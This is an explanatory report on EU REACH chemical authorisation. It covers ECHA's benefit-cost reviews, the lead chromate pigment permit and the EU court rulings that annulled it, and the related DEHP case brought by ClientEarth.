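In *Benefit-Cost Analysis in EU Chemicals Legislation* (2018), Stavros Georgiou, Christoph Rheinberger and Matti Vainio examined the analyses in over 100 applications. They adapted a general framework for judging regulatory impact assessments and considered each type of impact from society's point of view. Many applicants struggled to explain why the effects on their own business, or on other companies, mattered to society.

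Citing Georgiou and his co-authors, ECHA reported that applicants typically highlighted whatever supported a permit and ignored or misrepresented what weakened the case. Many left out competitors' gains, and some used turnover where they should have used profit. According to ChemSec's *Lost at SEA*, ECHA found in its earlier review of the first 100 opinions that applicants had overstated the benefits to society in 75% of cases.

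ECHA's 2021 review covered the applications on which its committees had given an opinion by December 2020. For 109 uses, ECHA had enough information to estimate the health risk in money. It converted the figures into annual amounts at a 4% discount rate. It used the lowest plausible estimates of benefit and the highest estimates of risk, so that any error would tend to count against the applicants.

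| Substance | Benefits of continued use (€ million a year) | Priced health risk (€ million a year) | Benefits per €1 of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium(VI) compounds | 8,320 | 462 | €18 |
| Lead chromates | 126.2 | 0.2 | €633 |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane | 89 | 0.03 | €3,487 |
| Diarsenic trioxide | 85 | 4.8 | €18 |
| Trichloroethylene | 68.3 | 2.4 | €29 |
| Technical MDA | 6.4 | 0.0004 | €17,326 |
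| MOCA | 0.4 | 0.1 | €4 |
| All 109 uses | 8,695 | 470 | €19 |

Chromium accounts for 96% of the total benefits and 98% of the monetised risk. A high ratio of benefits to risk does not guarantee a permit. The lead chromates had one of the highest ratios, but the Commission refused their supplier a permit in 2022.

At €3.8 million per death, the median in the committees' opinions, the priced risk corresponds to 124 cancer deaths a year. At the current upper value of €6.6 million, those deaths would cost about €820 million, still less than a tenth of the benefits, so using the higher value would not reverse the overall result.

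The benefit figure is less secure. Applicants had claimed that continued use of the carcinogens was worth €41.4 billion a year, and SEAC cut this to a fifth. The size of the cut shows that SEAC checked the claims and found them far too high. SEAC did not recalculate effects that applicants had quantified wrongly or left out, and only noted that they probably existed. ECHA warned that it would be "misleading to conclude" that its opinions had established the benefits conclusively.

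The risk estimates also had problems, though the corrections were smaller. The committees raised the applicants' risk estimate by 11%, from €423 million to €470 million. Eleven of the 109 uses accounted for more than 90% of the deaths that RAC added to the estimates. However, several large chromium applications assumed an exposure of 2 µg/m³, while measurements in several member states suggested about 1 µg/m³ in many plating shops. For those shops, the risk may be about half the estimate.

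ECHA has since reassessed the risks of certain chromium(VI) substances, along with the economic effects of limiting them, for a proposed EU-wide restriction. The UK's Chemical Industries Association says the restriction could replace the authorisation requirement for these substances.

### The dispute over the method

ClientEarth argued in *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021) that the method itself protects existing businesses because it counts their losses in detail and neglects almost everything else. When ECHA was drafting its guidance, several member states wanted the baseline to be a world in which companies had stopped using the substance, but the Commission insisted on continued use.

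In principle, the choice of baseline should not matter, since the difference between two scenarios is the same in either direction. ClientEarth was concerned, however, that an applicant who starts from its current business lists what it would lose and may overlook what makers of safer products would gain. It also complained that ECHA's checklist for SEAC and its practical guide for applicants ignored the benefits of switching.

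ClientEarth had a similar complaint about effects that are hard to quantify. The plumbing company Viega described in detail what a refusal would mean for itself, its workers and its market, but left blank the part of the form on other effects on society. The tap maker Oras said it had left out how the effects would fall on different social groups because it could not quantify them. ECHA's 2011 guidance covers unpriced effects and includes methods such as multi-criteria analysis, which compares options without converting everything into money. ClientEarth acknowledged this but argued that ECHA gives detailed instructions for pricing effects and no comparable method for accounting for the rest.

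One of ECHA's examples for applicants came from the tap maker Grohe. For one use of chromium trioxide, Grohe priced the cancer risk at €7,099 and the cost of closing its plant and relocating at €183 million. The closure cost is more than 25,000 times the cancer risk, so the benefit of continued use would still outweigh the harm if Grohe had underestimated that risk a thousandfold. The important question is whether Grohe would really have closed the plant, which a more precise value for a cancer case does not help to answer.

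ClientEarth also objected to using survey answers from the general public to price the risk to particular workers, who might demand far more to accept a risk of cancer. Asking the workers directly would also be problematic, because their jobs may depend on the permit, and those with few other options might accept the risk for very little money. Using a common value at least treats a death in one factory like a death in another, but a single total still doesn't show that the workers bear the risk while the owners and customers receive much of the benefit.

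The most serious criticism is that SEAC depends on the applicant for information. In 2011, SEAC decided to consider only what the applicant submits and what comes in through the public consultation, although some of its members initially objected. ClientEarth accepted that this rule has a basis in the law and takes account of the unequal resources of SEAC's members. But since third parties seldom contribute, the applicant's account often goes unchallenged.

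The best evidence that SEAC's scrutiny works is that it cut the claimed benefits by four-fifths. If the remaining benefits were still overstated fivefold, the true benefits would be almost four times the priced risk. But the plating example shows that a wrong non-use scenario can inflate the benefit almost nineteenfold, which would be enough to eliminate the average margin.

The cost of applying offers some protection against such errors. Applicants reported an average cost of close to €200,000 per use in an ECHA survey with a 40% response rate, so a firm that could switch for €210,000 would gain little by applying. This argument is weaker for firms that rely on a supplier's permit.

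ClientEarth held that the Commission must consider more than what is in the file, but found that it tended to refer to the committees' opinions and added little reasoning of its own. The Commission had also persuaded ECHA to put a conclusion on proportionality back into SEAC's opinions, despite the European Parliament's earlier objection. This makes it easier for the Commission to treat SEAC's check of the applicant's figures as the decision itself.

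ClientEarth wanted the planned reform of REACH to end reliance on this kind of analysis. Assessors would examine the applicant's costs as part of the analysis of alternatives and ask how important the substance's function is to health, safety or the functioning of society. A shiny finish on a door handle would have a weaker case for authorisation than a coating that keeps an aircraft part from corroding, even if it brought in more money. The Commission gave up the reform, so the existing test remains in force.

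## The lead chromate file, from application to permit

The lead chromate file concerns two pigments, lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red. According to ECHA, the yellow combines lead chromate with lead sulphate, and the red also contains lead molybdate. Both are bright and durable. Companies use them in paint for bridges and other steel structures, in warning signs and in yellow road markings. The Government of Canada's *C.I. Pigment Yellow 34* also lists buses, ambulances, fire trucks, plastics and printing inks.

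The pigments are dangerous because they contain lead, which can harm the nervous system and children's brain development, and chromium(VI), which can cause lung tumours, as ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) explains. ECHA lists the yellow pigment as a carcinogen that may also damage the unborn child. RAC could not establish a safe level of exposure for either effect, so authorisation was possible only through the socio-economic route.

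### What DCC asked for

DCC Maastricht applied on behalf of a Canadian pigment maker, Dominion Colour Corporation (DCC). By then the pigments had no producer left in the EU, according to EEB's *Canadian company pushes toxic substances back into EU paints* (2019). The application covered six uses, which made up almost the whole industrial market: mixing the powder into paint, painting metal in factories, painting metal and roads on site, mixing the powder into premixes for plastics, colouring plastics with those premixes, and laying hot-melt road markings. DCC said products such as cranes, steel bridges, car boot covers and pharmaceutical waste containers needed the pigments.

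In ClientEarth's *Request for Internal Review of Commission Decision C(2016)5644* (2016), four environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider the permit and quoted the application at length. They chose passages that helped their case, but the quotations show that DCC compared other pigments with its own on shade, colour strength, opacity, durability and resistance to heat. It did not say how much of each quality a crane or a road sign needs. An alternative could therefore fail because its durability was "poorer", even if it was durable enough.

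DCC considered bismuth vanadate "the least bad alternative" for the yellow, but objected that its shade was lighter and that it cost about six times as much. DCC predicted that demand would fall by 20% to 90%, depending on the market and the replacement. ClientEarth replied that this showed only that the alternative was more expensive. DCC had not worked out whether a company using it could still make a profit, which is the criterion ECHA suggests.

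DCC also argued from safety. Yellow paint warns people about dangerous moving parts on farm and construction machinery, and DCC said no other colour stood out so well against such varied backgrounds. This is a reason to paint the parts yellow, but to justify the lead pigment, DCC would also have had to show that workers fail to notice the slightly lighter yellow.

### What rival producers told ECHA

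The consultation ran from 12 February to 9 April 2014, according to ECHA's *Public consultations on alternatives to the uses of diarsenic trioxide* (2014). Several large companies used it to contradict DCC.

The chemicals company BASF said that most of its customers had switched to formulations without lead chromate or had recipes ready. It expected production capacity to be sufficient and noted that DCC itself sold pigments for lead-free formulations. The paint maker AkzoNobel had stopped using lead compounds in all its products by the end of 2011 and reported no customer resistance or lost business. Its lead-free paints were already on petrochemical pipes, crane arms, farm machinery and steel bridges, several of which DCC had named as products that needed lead chromate.

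Both companies stood to gain if DCC lost its permit, so their general praise for the alternatives deserves some caution. AkzoNobel's sales record is better evidence, because customers who found the new paint inadequate could have switched to a competitor that still used lead.

The companies also described replacing lead chromates with combinations of pigments. According to ClientEarth, DCC had instead disqualified the alternatives one by one because each fell short on some criterion. BASF explained that paint and plastics makers normally combine several pigments, and that a lead-free combination could even be cheaper for some shades. A pigment that is six times as expensive does not make the finished paint six times as expensive, and a weakness in one pigment may not matter if another makes up for it.

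The British Coatings Federation, whose members accounted for 95% of UK sales of coatings, inks and wallcoverings, disputed the safety argument. It said that lead chromates gave paint its colour but did not prevent corrosion or help the paint stick, and that for a safety yellow "the exact shade of paint is not that important". Product Markings, a British supplier of road-marking materials, had stopped using the pigments six months earlier and reported no problems.

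DCC said that several governments required bright yellow or red road markings. The Swedish Chemicals Agency answered that Sweden required white markings and that DCC had not identified the national rules it relied on. DCC then cited a British defence guide that required yellow airfield paint to contain at least 27% lead chromate. ClientEarth could not find the specification and suspected that the guide was out of date. Sweden's white markings show that roads can do without yellow paint, but not that another yellow pigment would last as long in a country whose rules require yellow.

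DCC's main reply to BASF and AkzoNobel was that some customers could not switch. It pointed to many hundreds of supporting comments, mostly from small and medium-sized firms with a specific product for a "niche application". The number of comments is a poor guide to the number of firms, because ECHA ran twelve consultations, one for each use of each pigment, and a firm that sent ten comments to each could account for 120. Only six supporters gave their names. ClientEarth estimated the total at about 16 companies, but it had to assume that the anonymous firms commented as often as the named ones.

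Even if all these firms were right, the reply undermined DCC's application as drafted. The lack of an alternative in one niche could justify a permit for that niche, but DCC had asked for a permit to paint machines, vehicles, structures, signs, road furniture, "etc."

### What the committees made of the evidence

RAC and SEAC adopted their opinions on 11 December 2014. RAC accepted that the protective measures would limit the risk if companies applied them as described. But it also warned in its opinions, as the European Commission later recorded, that some of the protection factors might not be achievable in practice and that the application relied too heavily on protective equipment. At a meeting in September 2014, several members had questioned this equipment, which seemed to offer unusually high protection.

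EEB added that DCC had calculated exposure only from models and had not given the number of exposed workers. It also said that RAC had recalculated the risk figures. RAC accepted that DCC need not assess exposure through the environment, because the predicted levels were far below the background level. ClientEarth objected that DCC had considered releases while workers apply the paint but not releases as the paint ages.

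SEAC had to decide whether DCC or its rivals were right about the alternatives. In its opinion on professional painting and road marking, it summarised the critical comments and DCC's replies, then wrote that it "tends to agree with the applicant" that no alternative was technically suitable. According to ClientEarth, SEAC gave no technical assessment of its own to explain why it found DCC's replies more convincing. The Commission similarly wrote in 2022 that SEAC had not addressed the major uncertainties about alternatives.

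SEAC did give some reasons. It said that none of the alternatives DCC had identified met the same technical requirements as the yellow pigment, and that the comments tended to confirm that most were more expensive. It also cited a merger case in which the Commission had placed bismuth vanadate and lead chromates in separate product markets.

The merger case is weak support because merger control uses a different test from REACH. Under REACH, the question is whether the other pigment would work. In merger control, the Commission asks whether enough customers would switch products after a small, lasting price rise. Customers may stay with lead chromate because it is much cheaper, which would put the two pigments in separate markets even if both made good crane paint.

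SEAC concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and recommended a review period of twelve years for four of the uses. It recommended seven years for the two that included road marking, because it was less sure of DCC's claims about them.

### The vote and the permit

The Commission received the opinions on 2 January 2015, but the REACH Committee did not vote until 6–7 July 2016, according to National Law Review's *REACH Committee Approves Authorization For Lead Pigments Despite NGOs' Efforts* (2016). During the discussions, two member states and Norway said nobody used lead chromates in yellow road markings on their territory. One of those member states had banned this use 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the permit, three, including Sweden, voted against it, and two abstained, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

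In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016), the European Commission reported SEAC's confirmation that there were no suitable alternatives (recital 6) and concluded that the six uses "should therefore be authorised" (recital 7). But it also admitted "difficulties in fully ascertaining" that no workable alternative existed for everything the uses covered (recitals 8, 9 and 12). The Commission thus granted the permit for all six uses based on a finding that it was not sure held for all of them.

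It responded to the doubt first by shortening the review periods, which ran from the sunset date of 21 May 2015.

| Use of each pigment | SEAC's recommendation | Commission's decision | End of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing powder into solvent-based paint | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Painting metal in industry | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Professional painting of metal and roads | 7 years | 4 years | 21 May 2019 |
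| Mixing powder into premixes for plastics | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Colouring plastics in industry | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Professional hot-melt road marking | 7 years | 4 years | 21 May 2019 |

The shorter periods had some effect. To keep the two professional uses, DCC had to file a review report by 21 November 2017, less than fifteen months after it got the permit. It never filed one, so both uses lapsed. Whatever its reasons, DCC gave up two uses for which it had said there was no alternative.

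The Commission also allowed customers to use a pigment only if the required performance was "technically achievable only by using that substance" and was necessary for the intended use. Performance could mean shade, opacity, durability, heat resistance or a few other qualities, alone or in combination. A crane maker that could get adequate paint from AkzoNobel therefore had no right to use lead chromate, even though the permit listed the painting of machines.

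But the crane maker would be the first to judge whether the other paint was adequate, and it might prefer the cheaper pigment. The Commission required customers to send ECHA a detailed justification of their need by 30 June 2017, and national authorities could ask them to substantiate it. ECHA would pass the information to DCC. By 31 December 2017, DCC had to report to the Commission on the four longer uses and describe them more precisely. The Commission therefore authorised the pigments almost sixteen months before it would learn which products needed them.

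DCC helped its customers make their case. Its worked example for coatings, available as HMG Paints' *Assessment of DCC PY.34 & PR.104 End Uses & Alternates*, has a section for "Technical Evidence of Alternate Deficiencies". It compares the opacity of DCC's yellow with that of a more transparent organic pigment and gives results from a year of weathering in Florida. Such tests can show that an alternative performs worse, but not that the customer's product needs the better performance.

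Other conditions limited quantity and exposure. DCC could sell no more than 2,100 tonnes of the yellow and 900 tonnes of the red a year. The Commission based these limits on the quantities in the application, so the caps prevented growth but did not force a reduction. Customers had to train workers to use protective equipment and, on request, give the authorities their data on lead in workers' bodies and chromium in the air. The permit did not cover road marking in countries that already prohibited the pigments for that purpose.

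### Whether doubt should have meant refusal

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that the application was broad. AkzoNobel and DCC could both be right, AkzoNobel that most customers had an alternative and DCC that some did not. A refusal would have taken the pigments from both groups. The performance condition was meant to keep the pigments available only to customers who needed them. ECHA's committees could not make that distinction because they do not split broad uses.

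The Commission was also stricter than its expert committee, and it dealt with the doubt in an established way. A 2013 SEAC paper, which ClientEarth (2021) criticised, recommended a short review period when the alternatives were uncertain. In the later court case, the Commission argued that every technical assessment involves uncertainty, because new information may always overturn it, so nobody could ever get a permit if any doubt ruled one out.

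The low estimate of the risk also seemed to favour a permit. SEAC expected little health gain from a refusal, and ECHA later put the benefits of continued use at several hundred times the monetary value of the risk. By those estimates, a mistaken refusal would cost far more than a mistaken permit. But the estimates rested on the assumption that customers could not easily switch, so they could not settle the doubt about alternatives.

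The Commission's defence was also inconsistent. It acknowledged in court that alternatives were on the market but said none of them counted because it had accepted no loss of performance. Yet the permit required customers, even small paint shops, to show that they needed the extra performance, which was more than the Commission had asked of DCC.

Sweden argued that the Commission knew that several member states had almost entirely phased out lead chromates and that there were plenty of alternatives, as EVISA's *EU court rules Commission authorisation of lead chromate pigments was illegal* (2019) reports. Sweden itself had not used such paints for 30 years. A whole country's experience over three decades is stronger evidence than a few favourable trials, although it cannot prove that every niche product elsewhere could switch. Sweden did not have to prove that, because the burden of proof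 lay with DCC.

The permit also affected companies that had already paid to reformulate their paints without lead chromates. They now had to compete with a cheaper pigment that the law was supposed to phase out. In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), an agency official said that being ahead in replacing hazardous substances should pay.

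ClientEarth and its partners called the permit a "blindfolded authorisation" because the Commission had granted it before asking for essential evidence. The Commission refused their request for a review. On 28 November 2016, Sweden asked the EU's General Court to annul the permit.

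## Why the EU courts annulled the permit

On 7 March 2019, the EU's General Court annulled the lead chromate permit in *Sweden v Commission* (case T-837/16). The Commission appealed, and on 25 February 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment (case C-389/19 P). Both courts found that the Commission had granted the permit before establishing that no suitable alternative existed.

The General Court heard Sweden's case first, and the Court of Justice heard the appeal. Accounts of the case often name the wrong court. For example, ChemSec attributed the first ruling to the "European Court of Justice" in *The Swedish Government sued the EU Commission* (2019). The mistake is understandable, because the two courts together make up the institution called the Court of Justice of the European Union.

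The General Court annulled the permit in 2019. Readers may confuse this judgment with one from the following month, in which the same chamber rejected ClientEarth's challenge to a different permit.

### From the burden of proof to refusal

Sweden's main argument was that the Commission had breached Article 60(4), which sets the two requirements for the socio-economic route. Sérafin, in the French case note *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation*, divides this argument into three parts. Sweden said that the Commission had made no assessment of its own, had granted the permit without properly establishing that there were no alternatives, and had wrongly used conditions and short review periods to make up for gaps in the analysis. The General Court annulled the permit on the second point and saw no need to rule separately on the other two (paragraph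 106), although its reasoning also covers the conditions attached to the permit.

The General Court began with the burden of proof and held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available (paragraph 77). Article 60(4) is not entirely clear on this. It allows a permit "if it is shown" that the benefits outweigh the risk "and if there are no suitable alternative substances", but does not expressly require anyone to show the second condition. The court read the article together with recital 69, where "if it can be shown" applies to both conditions.

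The Commission must then verify that the conditions are met (paragraph 78). According to Sérafin, the court said the Commission must help establish the facts by its own means, rather than act as an arbiter who decides only on the evidence others put forward. It may adopt the opinion of an ECHA committee, but only after checking the reasoning. ClientEarth's *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives* (2019), written with ChemSec, points out that the Commission must put questions to the committee if that reasoning is not "full, consistent and relevant" (paragraph 68).

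If doubt remains after all this work, the applicant has not met the burden of proof, and the Commission must refuse the permit (paragraph 79). Suppose a pigment supplier says that no other paint works on cranes, a rival says that its own paint does, and the Commission cannot tell who is right. Under paragraph 79, the Commission must refuse the supplier a permit, even if nobody proves that the rival's paint works. In 2016, the Commission instead dealt with this kind of doubt by granting a permit for a shorter time.

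The Commission also cannot rely on an assumption that the information before it has not confirmed (paragraph 81). The General Court took this rule from *Commission v MTU Friedrichshafen*, a 2009 state aid case in which the rule protected a company from an unproven assumption by the Commission. In the lead chromates case, the rule worked against the company seeking the permit, because that company had the burden of proof.

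Article 60 allows the Commission to attach conditions and a review period to a permit. But the Commission may not use conditions to fill gaps in its own assessment of whether the applicant has passed the test (paragraph 83). For instance, it can require better ventilation at a plating firm that has no alternative to the chemical, but it can't give the firm a permit and ask it to find out afterwards whether an alternative exists.

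If third parties or member states contradict the applicant's analysis, the Commission must examine the alternatives more thoroughly (paragraph 84). It may still grant the permit despite such objections if the remaining uncertainty is negligible after it has made a detailed examination and checked enough significant and reliable information (paragraph 86).

### What went wrong in the lead chromate file

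The General Court examined what the Commission knew when it granted the permit. Several member states and companies had contradicted DCC's analysis, and even SEAC had acknowledged some uncertainty. One contributor to the consultation had suggested that, under certain conditions, alternatives were available on the EU market for every use in the application (paragraph 90).

The Commission investigated further, but mainly by asking DCC for more information. According to the court, this did nothing to clarify which uses had no alternative (paragraph 101). The Commission also failed to explain why industry could not use the alternatives that Sweden had identified.

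DCC made this harder by defining the uses broadly. An applicant that does so risks letting doubt about one product undermine the case for all the others covered by the same use (paragraph 94).

The doubt also affected uses earlier in the supply chain. Two of DCC's six uses were mixing pigment powder into paint or into premixes for plastics. A pigment does not yet perform its function during mixing, so the applicant has to analyse the alternatives for the finished product (paragraph 95). To justify the mixing, DCC therefore needed to know what its customers' customers would paint.

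Finally, the court relied on the text of the permit. The recitals showed that the Commission still had doubts (paragraph 96). The court read the performance condition as an instruction to customers to stop using the pigments whenever they found an alternative (paragraph 97). The permit also required customers to prove their need after the decision, which the court saw as a further sign of doubt (paragraph 98).

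### The Commission's three grounds of appeal

ECHA supported the Commission's appeal, while Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament supported Sweden. The Commission accepted that the applicant has the burden of proof, but argued in its first ground of appeal that the General Court had set a standard of proof nobody could meet, because new information may always overturn a technical assessment.

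The Court of Justice read paragraph 79 as a rule about what happens when an applicant's evidence falls short, not about how much evidence is enough. The paragraph does look stricter when read alone, since it refers to "uncertainties" without specifying how large they must be, but the Court pointed out that the General Court had expressly tolerated negligible uncertainty in paragraph 86. The applicant therefore does not have to establish "with absolute certainty" that there are no alternatives. This answered the objection but left the required level of proof undefined.

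In its third ground, which the court took second, the Commission argued that it had granted only a partial authorisation, limited to cases where no alternative was available. It said a regulator should be able to limit a permit by the performance a user needs, and that national inspectors could then check compliance without assessing the alternatives themselves.

The Court of Justice answered that the limit was "not a true restriction", because it repeated a condition that Article 60(4) already imposes. Nobody could tell from the limit which uses the Commission had authorised. An inspector in a crane factory would have had to decide whether the crane needed lead chromate, a question the Commission was supposed to answer before granting the permit.

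The court did not rule out limits based on performance. A permit for "coating furnace flanges that must survive 500°C" would set such a limit, and an inspector could check it with a thermometer. The coating firm would know which parts it may treat, whereas the condition in the lead chromate permit only required the firm to obey the law.

The remaining ground concerned the Commission's discretion. The Commission argued that judging whether an alternative is technically feasible requires first deciding how much loss of performance is acceptable. It said it had decided to accept none and had found that no alternative met that standard. It had therefore never been uncertain, it argued, and the General Court had mistaken a policy choice for doubt. The Commission also argued that, by annulling the permit without finding a manifest error, the General Court had substituted its own judgement for the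 Commission's.

The Court of Justice found that the criticised paragraphs did not deny the Commission this discretion. The General Court had concluded that the Commission acted too early, and it had based this on doubts the Commission itself expressed in the permit, not on its own view of which paint was good enough for a crane.

### Why the Commission may not insist on zero loss of performance

In paragraph 56 of its judgment, the Court of Justice added that the permit would have been unlawful even if the Commission's account had been correct. A rule that replacement must never reduce performance adds a condition that REACH does not contain. It is also likely to prevent replacement and so deprive the regulation of much of its effect.

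The permit was therefore unlawful whichever standard the Commission had used to judge the alternatives. If it had accepted some loss of performance, it did not know whether the alternatives were good enough and could not grant the permit. Accepting no loss would have removed that doubt, but that test was unlawful.

A zero-loss rule would favour existing substances because an alternative would have to match them on every quality compared. The permit named six qualities, including shade, opacity and heat stability. If a rival pigment had an 80% chance of at least matching lead chromate on each quality, and the six chances were independent, its chance of matching on all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A pigment that was much better on five qualities and slightly worse on the sixth would fail. The applicant also chooses which qualities to compare, so it could make the test harder by adding a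 seventh. It could then keep using a carcinogen because of a small colour difference that no user would mind.

However, the court objected only to ruling out any loss of performance "as a matter of principle". An applicant may still present evidence that a particular use tolerates none. If an alternative makes an aircraft part fail just below the load it must survive, even that small loss rules the alternative out. The Commission may also still set an acceptable level of loss, as long as it leaves room for replacement.

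The court did not strictly need paragraph 56 to reach its result, since it had already found that the Commission had doubts. But the paragraph weakens the kind of comparison DCC had made between its own pigments and the others.

### Why ClientEarth lost a similar case

In its appeal, the Commission relied on *ClientEarth v Commission* (T-108/17), which the EU General Court decided on 4 April 2019. That case concerned DEHP, a plastic softener that can harm reproduction. Three recycling companies had obtained a permit to sell and process recycled PVC that contained it. The DEHP was mostly an unwanted impurity for them, though it reduced the amount of new softener their customers needed to add.

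Sweden could challenge the permit directly because the EU treaties let member states challenge Commission decisions. An environmental group normally has to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually, and ClientEarth told the court it did not think it could. ClientEarth had instead asked the Commission to review the permit, then challenged the Commission's rejection of that request. Even if ClientEarth had won, the court could not have annulled the permit itself.

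This indirect route also requires the group to provide substantial evidence that raises "serious doubts" about the permit (paragraph 57). In court, the group can use only the arguments it made in its request (paragraph 55). ClientEarth told the judges that a company "uses" a substance only if it actively introduces it into an industrial process. It lost this argument partly because it had not put it clearly enough to the Commission.

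The standard of review was also demanding for the challenger. To prove a *manifest error* in the Commission's assessment of complex facts, a challenger needs evidence that makes the assessment implausible (paragraph 246). If the assessment could still be right, it stands, even if other experts would have reached a different one.

ClientEarth's main complaint about the alternatives concerned the recyclers' confidential figures for the cost of plastic waste. SEAC could not find enough public data to check these figures, but accepted them because nobody had contradicted them in the consultation. ClientEarth argued that this rewards applicants who hide unfavourable information, since outsiders can hardly contradict figures they cannot see.

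The General Court accepted that applicants might be inclined to hide such information, but noted that neither the Commission nor ECHA's committees can search premises or seize documents, as a competition authority can. SEAC had looked for other data, and ClientEarth had not said what else SEAC should have done. The court denied that this reversed the burden of proof (paragraphs 251 and 263). The recyclers had to prove their case to the Commission, while ClientEarth had to tell the court what was wrong with the Commission's conclusion.

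| | *Sweden v Commission* | *ClientEarth v Commission* |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Lead chromate pigments | Recycled PVC containing DEHP |
| Challenger | Member state | Environmental group |
| Decision under attack | The permit | The refusal to review the permit |
| State of the evidence | Rivals and member states contradicted the applicant | Nobody contradicted the applicants' prices |
| Result | Permit annulled | Challenge dismissed |

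The two judgments are compatible, but together they make the outcome depend heavily on whether anyone contradicts the applicant. If a rival does, the Commission has to investigate further, but otherwise it may accept figures that SEAC could not fully check. Third parties seldom submit information on alternatives, so many applicants will never face the stricter examination that DCC's file should have received.

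The April judgment also limits refusals. ClientEarth had argued that, under the precautionary principle, the Commission should have refused the permit because the risk to workers was uncertain. The court replied that this principle may justify a restrictive measure but does not require one (paragraph 284). The legislators had already weighed precaution against the interests of applicants when they wrote Article 60(4), so refusing an applicant who meets its conditions would be disproportionate (paragraph 294). The Commission thus has considerable freedom in assessing the facts but much less in deciding whether to grant the permit once it has assessed them. It must refuse if there is serious doubt about the alternatives and grant the permit if the applicant has met both conditions.

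ClientEarth also challenged the risk assessment in its appeal. ECHA had formally identified DEHP as a hormone disruptor in the environment in December 2014, a year and a half before the permit. But Annex XIV listed DEHP only for its effects on reproduction, and the General Court held that only the listed properties count. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, disagreed. Kokott concluded in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-458/19 P ClientEarth v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) that the Commission should not have disregarded the hormonal risk and that the court should annul the refusal to review the permit. But the judges dismissed the appeal on 6 October 2021, as Chemycal's *Court dismisses appeal on DEHP authorisation decision* reported.

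### Whether the courts reviewed procedure or substance

In the lead chromate case, the courts mostly reviewed how the Commission had reached its decision. They did not find that a suitable alternative existed for any of the six uses. The Commission could in principle have examined the evidence again, explained why the rival producers were wrong and granted a new permit for a well-defined set of products.

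The review was also partly substantive. The General Court had to assess the evidence to conclude that the remaining doubt was more than negligible. The Court of Justice described paragraph 86 of the General Court's judgment as an assessment of the facts, which it does not normally revisit on appeal. The ban on a zero-loss rule is substantive too, because it limits what the Commission may decide, however careful its procedure.

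The courts can examine the science more closely than this. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. It found that RAC had made a manifest error by failing to take proper account of the density of the particles in a decisive study. The Court of Justice later upheld the judgment, according to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*. The lead chromate judges did not examine any paint test this closely, because the Commission's own statements were enough to annul the permit.

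The Commission admitted its doubts in the recitals, and the courts used them against it. Unfortunately, the Commission's lawyers might conclude that the next permit should sound more confident.

Confident wording alone would not have saved this permit, however, because the Commission would still have had to explain why the statements in the file from BASF, AkzoNobel and several governments did not settle the matter. The greater danger is that the Commission keeps quiet about its doubts in a case where no rival or government has commented, which leaves a challenger with little evidence to use.

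### How much uncertainty is negligible

Neither court defined negligible uncertainty or gave an example of it. A limit on the percentage of untested uses would not help much, because the same percentage can leave negligible or serious doubt. Suppose the coating firm makes 50 kinds of furnace flange and has tested the safer primer, which burns off at 250°C, on 48 of them, leaving 4% untested. If the other two also reach 500°C, the doubt about them is negligible, because a test is unlikely to show that the primer survives. If they only reach 240°C, the primer may well work, and whether the firm needs a permit for those two depends on whether it does.

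A better test is therefore whether settling the doubt could change the answer for a use the permit covers. In the lead chromate case it clearly could, because if AkzoNobel was right about its paint, DCC's customers did not need lead chromate for cranes, farm machinery or steel bridges.

In 2019, ClientEarth and ChemSec proposed a stricter test, under which uncertainty is never negligible if it casts doubt on the reliability of the applicant's information or leaves a contradiction with third-party evidence unexplained. They also rejected supply chain complexity as an excuse, because a company should know what its substance is used for and what its customers need.

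This is demanding for a supplier with hundreds of customers, some of whom sell to other firms. But the supplier can apply only for the uses it understands and leave customers with other uses to apply for themselves. Contradictions over minor details are a harder problem. If a rival disputes the price of an alternative by 2%, and the alternative would cost ten times what the applicant can afford, refusing the permit because of the dispute would make little sense.

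In *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021), ClientEarth asked SEAC to label each remaining uncertainty as negligible or not, and to distinguish missing data from data that experts interpret differently. Its example was an application by Limburgse Urethane Castings to use MOCA, a carcinogen used in making plastics. SEAC was unsure whether and when the company would find a successful replacement, but did not say how much this mattered to its conclusion. With a label, the Commission would at least have known whether SEAC thought the doubt was serious enough for a refusal.

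### How industry lawyers and campaigners read the judgments

In *Expert focus key REACH authorization judgments offer lessons companies*, the law firm Keller and Heckman treated the two 2019 judgments mainly as advice on how to prepare a robust application, though it thought they also raised "more fundamental questions". The lesson for companies from the pigment case is to define their uses narrowly and answer critical comments with evidence about the products concerned. The DEHP case offers them some reassurance, since an environmental group will find it difficult to overturn a permit based on uncontradicted evidence.

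Campaigners saw the pigment case as correcting the whole system. In its *Letter Commissioners on Lead Chromates judgement* (2019), EEB called the ruling a "strong precedent" for interpreting REACH according to its aim of protecting health and the environment. After the appeal, the campaign network IPEN, in *EU court closes door unjustified use dangerous chemicals*, called for structural change in how ECHA and the Commission assess applications.

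In its 2019 judgment, the General Court required a substitution plan only where suitable alternatives are available in general (paragraphs 75 and 76), as the European Commission recognised in its 2020 note. The campaigners ClientEarth and ChemSec read the judgment too broadly in their checklist, where they tell SEAC to recommend a refusal whenever the applicant has not supplied a plan for every use.

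According to ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, the group and ChemSec called the annulled permit "the tip of the iceberg" in an open letter to the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton. A judgment on one permit cannot prove that others were unlawful too. But the Commission had responded to doubt in DCC's case by following SEAC's 2013 advice on review periods, not by devising an approach for that application. ClientEarth found that advice still in place in October 2021, seven months after the Court of Justice had ruled.

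## What the annulments changed in practice

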